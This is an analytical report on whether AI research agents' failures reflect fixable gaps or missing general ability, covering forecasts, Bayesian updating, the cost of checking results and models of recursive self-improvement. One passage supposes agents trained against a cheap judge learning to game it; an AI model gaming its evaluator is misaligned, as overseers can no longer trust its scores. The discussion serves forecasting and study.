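The gap for feedback loops is the closest to open-ended research. It makes up about 14% of the sum of Lifland's medians, 9% of Jurkovic's and 25% of FutureSearch's. Lifland argues that the gap is small because a long project contains many steps without good feedback, so an agent that can finish such a project has already learned most of what it needs for vaguer work.

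He also gave a reason to doubt this. Progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. He thought agents might keep improving on checkable tasks largely by trying many things and seeing what works, which wouldn't help them much with vague tasks.

The forecast only partly fits the fixable-gap view. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that the sizes of the gaps are correlated, so if one is hard to close, the others probably will be too. Their definition of a superhuman coder also covers coding an experiment but not choosing which one to run, so such a coder could still explore too narrowly. However, they expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research judgement of a median researcher at a leading company.

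In May 2025, Lifland moved his median date in this model from late 2028 to early 2030. The project may since have become more confident of an early date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a November 2026 update whose title places the intelligence explosion, in which AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, in 2027 "After All".

### Missing parts of a mind

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks agents lack something more basic. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called agents "cognitively lacking" and compared today's models to a brain with many parts missing. For example, they don't learn continually, so each new session starts from the same point, while a person seems to turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge during sleep.

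His main example was his attempt to use agents on nanochat, a small program that covers every step of building a chatbot. He had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors. The agents kept trying to add the standard tool for this, although his program didn't need it. He concluded that they are "not very good at code that has never been written before", which is the kind of code AI research requires.

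Karpathy suspects that models rely too heavily on what they remember from the internet. He wants researchers to separate that knowledge from a "cognitive core" that keeps only the ability to solve problems. If he is right, this one weakness could explain a lot about how research agents behave. They would do well when a task resembles published work, such as reproducing a paper, and drift towards familiar experiments when the question is new.

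Kirgis and colleagues, who ran the shadow evaluations, also see signs of a weakness that extends beyond research. They connect the agents' uncreative responses to criticism with language models' known tendency not to question the premise of a request. Models still fall for trick questions in the SimpleBench benchmark, even though they now fail few of the harder technical questions in fields such as software engineering. A shared cause is more plausible if the same weakness appears in both trick questions and week-long research projects, but the two resemble each other only loosely.

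Karpathy doesn't fully hold the general-intelligence view either. He lists several missing abilities and calls the problems "tractable", and he says his estimate of a decade is an intuition from about 15 years in the field. He disagrees with Lifland and Jurkovic mainly about how much is missing and how hard it will be to add. He was also describing the models of late 2025. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, although that doesn't show how well they write unusual code.

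### What each view predicts

The two views agree that some failures exist today, so today's failures can't decide between them. They differ in what should happen next.

| | Fixable-gap view | General-intelligence view |
|---|---|---|
| Training against one failure | Removes it and leaves the others in place | Helps on similar tasks but not on new ones |
| Timing | Failures fade one at a time, depending on developers' efforts | Failures fade together |
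| Comparing developers | Each company's models have different weak points | A model that is better at one thing is better at the rest |
| Other kinds of task | Weaknesses can be specific to research | The same weakness appears in unrelated tasks |

Neither view rules out any of these outcomes. A developer may leave a fixable problem alone for years because it has other priorities, and a model with more general ability may still have bad habits from its training. So evidence can make either view more or less likely but can't prove it.

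### How far one persisting failure should move an opinion

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In terms of odds, it is:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence on one view / probability of the evidence on the other)

As an example with invented probabilities, suppose someone gives each view a 50% chance of being right. The probability that a failure survives three model generations might be 0.8 on the general-intelligence view but 0.3 on the fixable-gap view, because developers would have had about a year and a half to fix it. If the failure does survive, the probability of the general-intelligence view rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%.

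If the failure has lasted only one generation, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.7. Even a fixable failure usually lasts half a year, since developers may not have noticed it or may still be working on it. The probability of the general-intelligence view then rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%.

People who see the same evidence can still disagree, because their starting points matter as much as the evidence. A sceptic who initially gives the general-intelligence view a 20% probability would raise it to 40% after the failure persists for three generations, and a believer who starts at 80% would end at 91%.

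Choosing the failure after seeing the results weakens the evidence further. If each of the five failures in this report had a 0.3 chance of surviving three generations on the fixable-gap view, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. On the general-intelligence view it would be nearly 100%. Someone who gave the general-intelligence view a 50% chance, and then learned only that some failure persisted, should therefore raise that to about 55%.

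Unreliable measurement also weakens this evidence. Suppose that when a failure has faded, a study still reports it as persisting half the time, for instance because the study's judge must find a certain number of faults in every run. The probability of a report of persistence after three generations is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 on the general-intelligence view and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on the other. Such a report raises the probability of the general-intelligence view to 58% instead of 73%.

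### Why fading alone settles little

By the same arithmetic, a failure that fades within three generations should count heavily against the general-intelligence view. With the invented numbers above, the chance of fading is 0.2 if that view is right and 0.7 if the other is, so the probability of the general-intelligence view would fall from 50% to 22%.

The 0.2 probability rests on the assumption that agents lacked general ability throughout, but models became more generally capable over these years. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that the best systems in 2023 could complete only AI research tasks that take people seconds, while today's best systems complete tasks that take experts hours or days. If general ability comes in degrees and grew a lot, a believer in the general-intelligence view should also have expected some failures to fade. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 leaves the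 view at 46%, so the evidence hardly counts against it.

Whether several failures fade together is more informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of two failures has a 50% chance of fading on either view. On the fixable-gap view the two outcomes are independent, and on the general-intelligence view there is a 90% chance that both failures fade or both persist.

| What happens to the two failures | General-intelligence view | Fixable-gap view | General-intelligence view afterwards |
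|---|---|---|---|
| Both fade or both persist | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Only one fades | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% |

Agents became much better at repairing crashed code but kept committing to research ideas too early. Taken at face value, this uneven progress favours the view that the remaining failures are fixable gaps.

Someone who believes in general ability can reasonably reply that different tasks may need different amounts of it. Recognising that a whole project has failed might need much more than repairing a crash. The failures would then fade one after another even if only one ability were growing.

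This reply can be tested more strictly by comparing models from different companies. If one ability explains all the failures, models from every company should overcome them in the same order. If one company's model is better at debugging but worse at persisting at a task than another company's, a single scale can't describe both models.

The older models include at least one case like this. On MLE-bench, o1-preview produced a valid submission much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On PaperBench, o1 frequently stopped early, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that didn't. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks used different scaffolds and o1 is a later model than o1-preview. Someone who holds the general-intelligence view could also say that stopping early is a habit, not a sign of missing intelligence. That may be right, but it limits the view to the failures that are hardest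 to measure, such as narrow exploration.

### The cost of checking

A third explanation is that failures fade where developers can easily check success, because they can then use those checks to train models. Success in open-ended research is hard to check, so failures there would persist whether or not models lacked a general ability.

Karpathy's account of reinforcement learning shows why the cost of attempts and checks matters. A model attempts a maths problem hundreds of times, and a program compares each answer with the correct one. Training then strengthens every step in the successful attempts, including wrong turns the model recovered from. Karpathy thinks this is a terribly noisy way to learn, since a long attempt gets only one score at the end. It can still work for maths and coding because developers can afford to run a huge number of attempts and checks.

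Research papers don't allow this. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because expert grading takes days per paper. If a developer wanted to train a model on 10,000 attempts at open-ended questions, and each took an expert two days to grade, the grading would take 20,000 working days, or about 80 years for one person working 250 days a year.

If the resources needed for checking explain the pattern, persistence in open-ended work isn't evidence about general ability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the three explanations starts with a one-third chance. Suppose also that the probability of a failure in open-ended research surviving three generations is 0.8 if agents lack a general ability, 0.8 if checking takes too many resources, and 0.3 if neither obstacle exists. After the failure survives, the first two explanations each have a 42% chance and the last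 has 16%. As long as the failure is equally likely to survive under the first two explanations, its survival isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Agents on research that a program can score

If ease of checking explains where agents succeed, they should do well on difficult research when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues provide good evidence for this, listing several projects in which agents beat people on such tasks. In one, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher by Wen and colleagues (2026), agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Researchers care about this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A program scored each method by how well the strong model performed, and the agents improved on the results of people who had limited time.

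Questions like this are part of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and are not obviously easier than those in the shadow evaluations. The difference is that the agents could quickly find out whether an idea had worked. Kirgis and colleagues also cite agents that sped up the training of a small language model beyond the human baseline. In their own earlier project, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app without help, using a scaffold similar to the one in their later shadow evaluations.

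*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar split in developers' published reports on their own models. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems.

Jurkovic found an older sign of the same split in METR's data. He compared tasks that METR had rated as messier with cleaner ones, on the theory that messy tasks give less clear feedback. For tasks that take people less than an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks was about 60%, reached by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had passed that rate on the cleaner tasks 15 months earlier. For longer tasks the delay was about 7 months, at a success rate of about 10%. Because this comparison follows models over time, it suggests that they do come to succeed at messy tasks, but later than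 at clean ones. The messy tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Complex debugging problems in a benchmark normally have a known solution, so answers should be easy to check, yet models still often fail them. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Premature stopping is even easier to detect, and it persisted in OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5.5. So for a failure to fade, a developer must also use the check in training, and the model must succeed often enough to learn from its successes. These conditions make the explanation more realistic but harder to refute, since one can always say that a developer hasn't tried yet.

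Agents also need help with tasks shorter than the shadow evaluations. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully (Help Net Security, 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). Because the figure covers only successes, fewer than half of all attempts succeeded without help.

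The figure is better evidence of how far automation has come than of what agents lack. A person might intervene to supply a password, correct a misunderstanding or suggest a better experiment, and only the last would point to weak research judgement in the agent. Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision. It reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note. Both companies are reporting on their own products, and neither figure separates open-ended work from the rest.

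### Could a cheap judge settle it?

The best way to tell whether agents fail because their work is hard to check or because they lack a general ability would be to make an open-ended skill easy to check and then train agents on it. If they then explored more widely and wrote papers that experts accepted, the difficulty of checking was probably the obstacle. If their scores rose but experts still rejected the papers, either the judge was unreliable or the agents had learned to game it, and the general-intelligence view would become somewhat more plausible.

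Models may already be able to do part of such a judge's job. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. This supports the fixable-gap view, since agents are often said to lack the "taste" to choose good ideas. But besides ranking finished proposals, an agent in the middle of a project has to notice that its own idea is failing and think of another.

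Another possibility is that training on checkable work is enough, because the skills carry over to other work. Jurkovic considered this plausible in 2025, and Lifland was less sure. For Chan, Winter and colleagues, the key question is still how widely training on fast, checkable feedback generalises. They expect such training to suit AI research in particular, because an agent can change its own training process and measure whether progress speeds up.

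Someone who holds the general-intelligence view can accept all of this and still disagree. People learn to do research from a few projects, a few teachers and slow feedback. Karpathy points out that a person who solves a problem reviews what went well and what didn't, and he said in 2025 that language models had no equivalent. On this view, an agent that needs thousands of easily run checks to learn each new skill lacks the ability that matters, even if each skill is trainable in principle.

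### Few generations, two papers and interested researchers

The evidence on open-ended research is too recent to support strong conclusions. The shadow evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which belong to neighbouring generations, and no team has run agents from 2024 or 2025 on the same questions. The study by Lee and colleagues compares successive models on open problems, but only over a few months. The one-generation example, in which a 50% starting probability rises to 56%, is therefore the better guide for most failures in open-ended work.

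The newest models may already do better. Kirgis and colleagues have not yet tested Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 kept them from using it as the research agent. Outsiders who can test only restricted models may conclude that a failure persists when it has already faded in the models the company uses internally.

Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues chose them to represent experimental work at top conferences, and acknowledge that agents might do better on incremental questions that need less creativity. The company Intology says its system Zochi wrote a paper that was accepted to the main programme of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, with human help on the manuscript and the replies to reviewers. This may be a counterexample, but conference review is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the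 results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

Some members of the shadow-evaluation team disclosed doubts about runaway AI self-improvement, which could have influenced which questions they chose and how they described the failures. The team tried to limit this effect by including people with other expectations and by publishing the expert reviews. It released detailed logs for only one of the two projects, because the original paper for the other is not yet public.

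Some researchers on the other side have interests too. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies sell the systems in question, co-wrote the paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who hold university posts and have no such stake. Much of the paper's evidence on automation comes from the companies' own reports.

### Does automating AI research need open-ended skill at all?

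Companies might automate enough of AI research to speed up progress even if agents never learn to handle open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues concede this, writing that they don't know how much frontier work depends on open-ended research and how much consists of steadily improving a known score.

Cunningham and colleagues make the point with a model. They distinguish "narrow" ability, which helps to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ability, which helps with economically valuable work in general. Progress in algorithms speeds up by itself, without more people or computing power, if:

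s + r × c > 1

The term s is how strongly past improvements make new ones easier, r is how strongly narrow ability speeds up the discovery of improvements, and c is how strongly better algorithms raise narrow ability. Each is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. With invented values of s = 0.3, r = 0.5 and c = 1, the sum s + rc is 0.8 and progress slows down. If r rises to 0.8, the sum is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Broad ability doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent could be poor at most things and still drive this feedback loop.

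But narrow ability can run out of things to improve. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps, that agents can speed up only one of them, and that the overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each step as follows:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both steps start with an efficiency of 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. If agents make the second step ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises to 0.91, and if they make it a hundred times as efficient, it rises to 0.99. It can never exceed 1, so improving only the second step can at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as in designing a new model architecture. Progress would then come in a "growth spurt" that stops unless agents also learn to do the resource-intensive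 part.

Their rough calculation suggests that the loop isn't yet strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself. That would require a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising. The inputs are uncertain, and one comes from engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

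Chan, Winter and colleagues think that AI companies may automate their own research before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. They also say that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances fast enough elsewhere. But they call the evidence for this indirect and say that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

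A persisting failure can therefore be a sign that agents lack general ability without preventing the automation of AI research. It prevents automation only if the research depends on the missing skill and agents can't compensate by making more attempts at work that can be checked. Studies of agents can measure the skill, but only data from inside the companies can show how much their progress depends on it.
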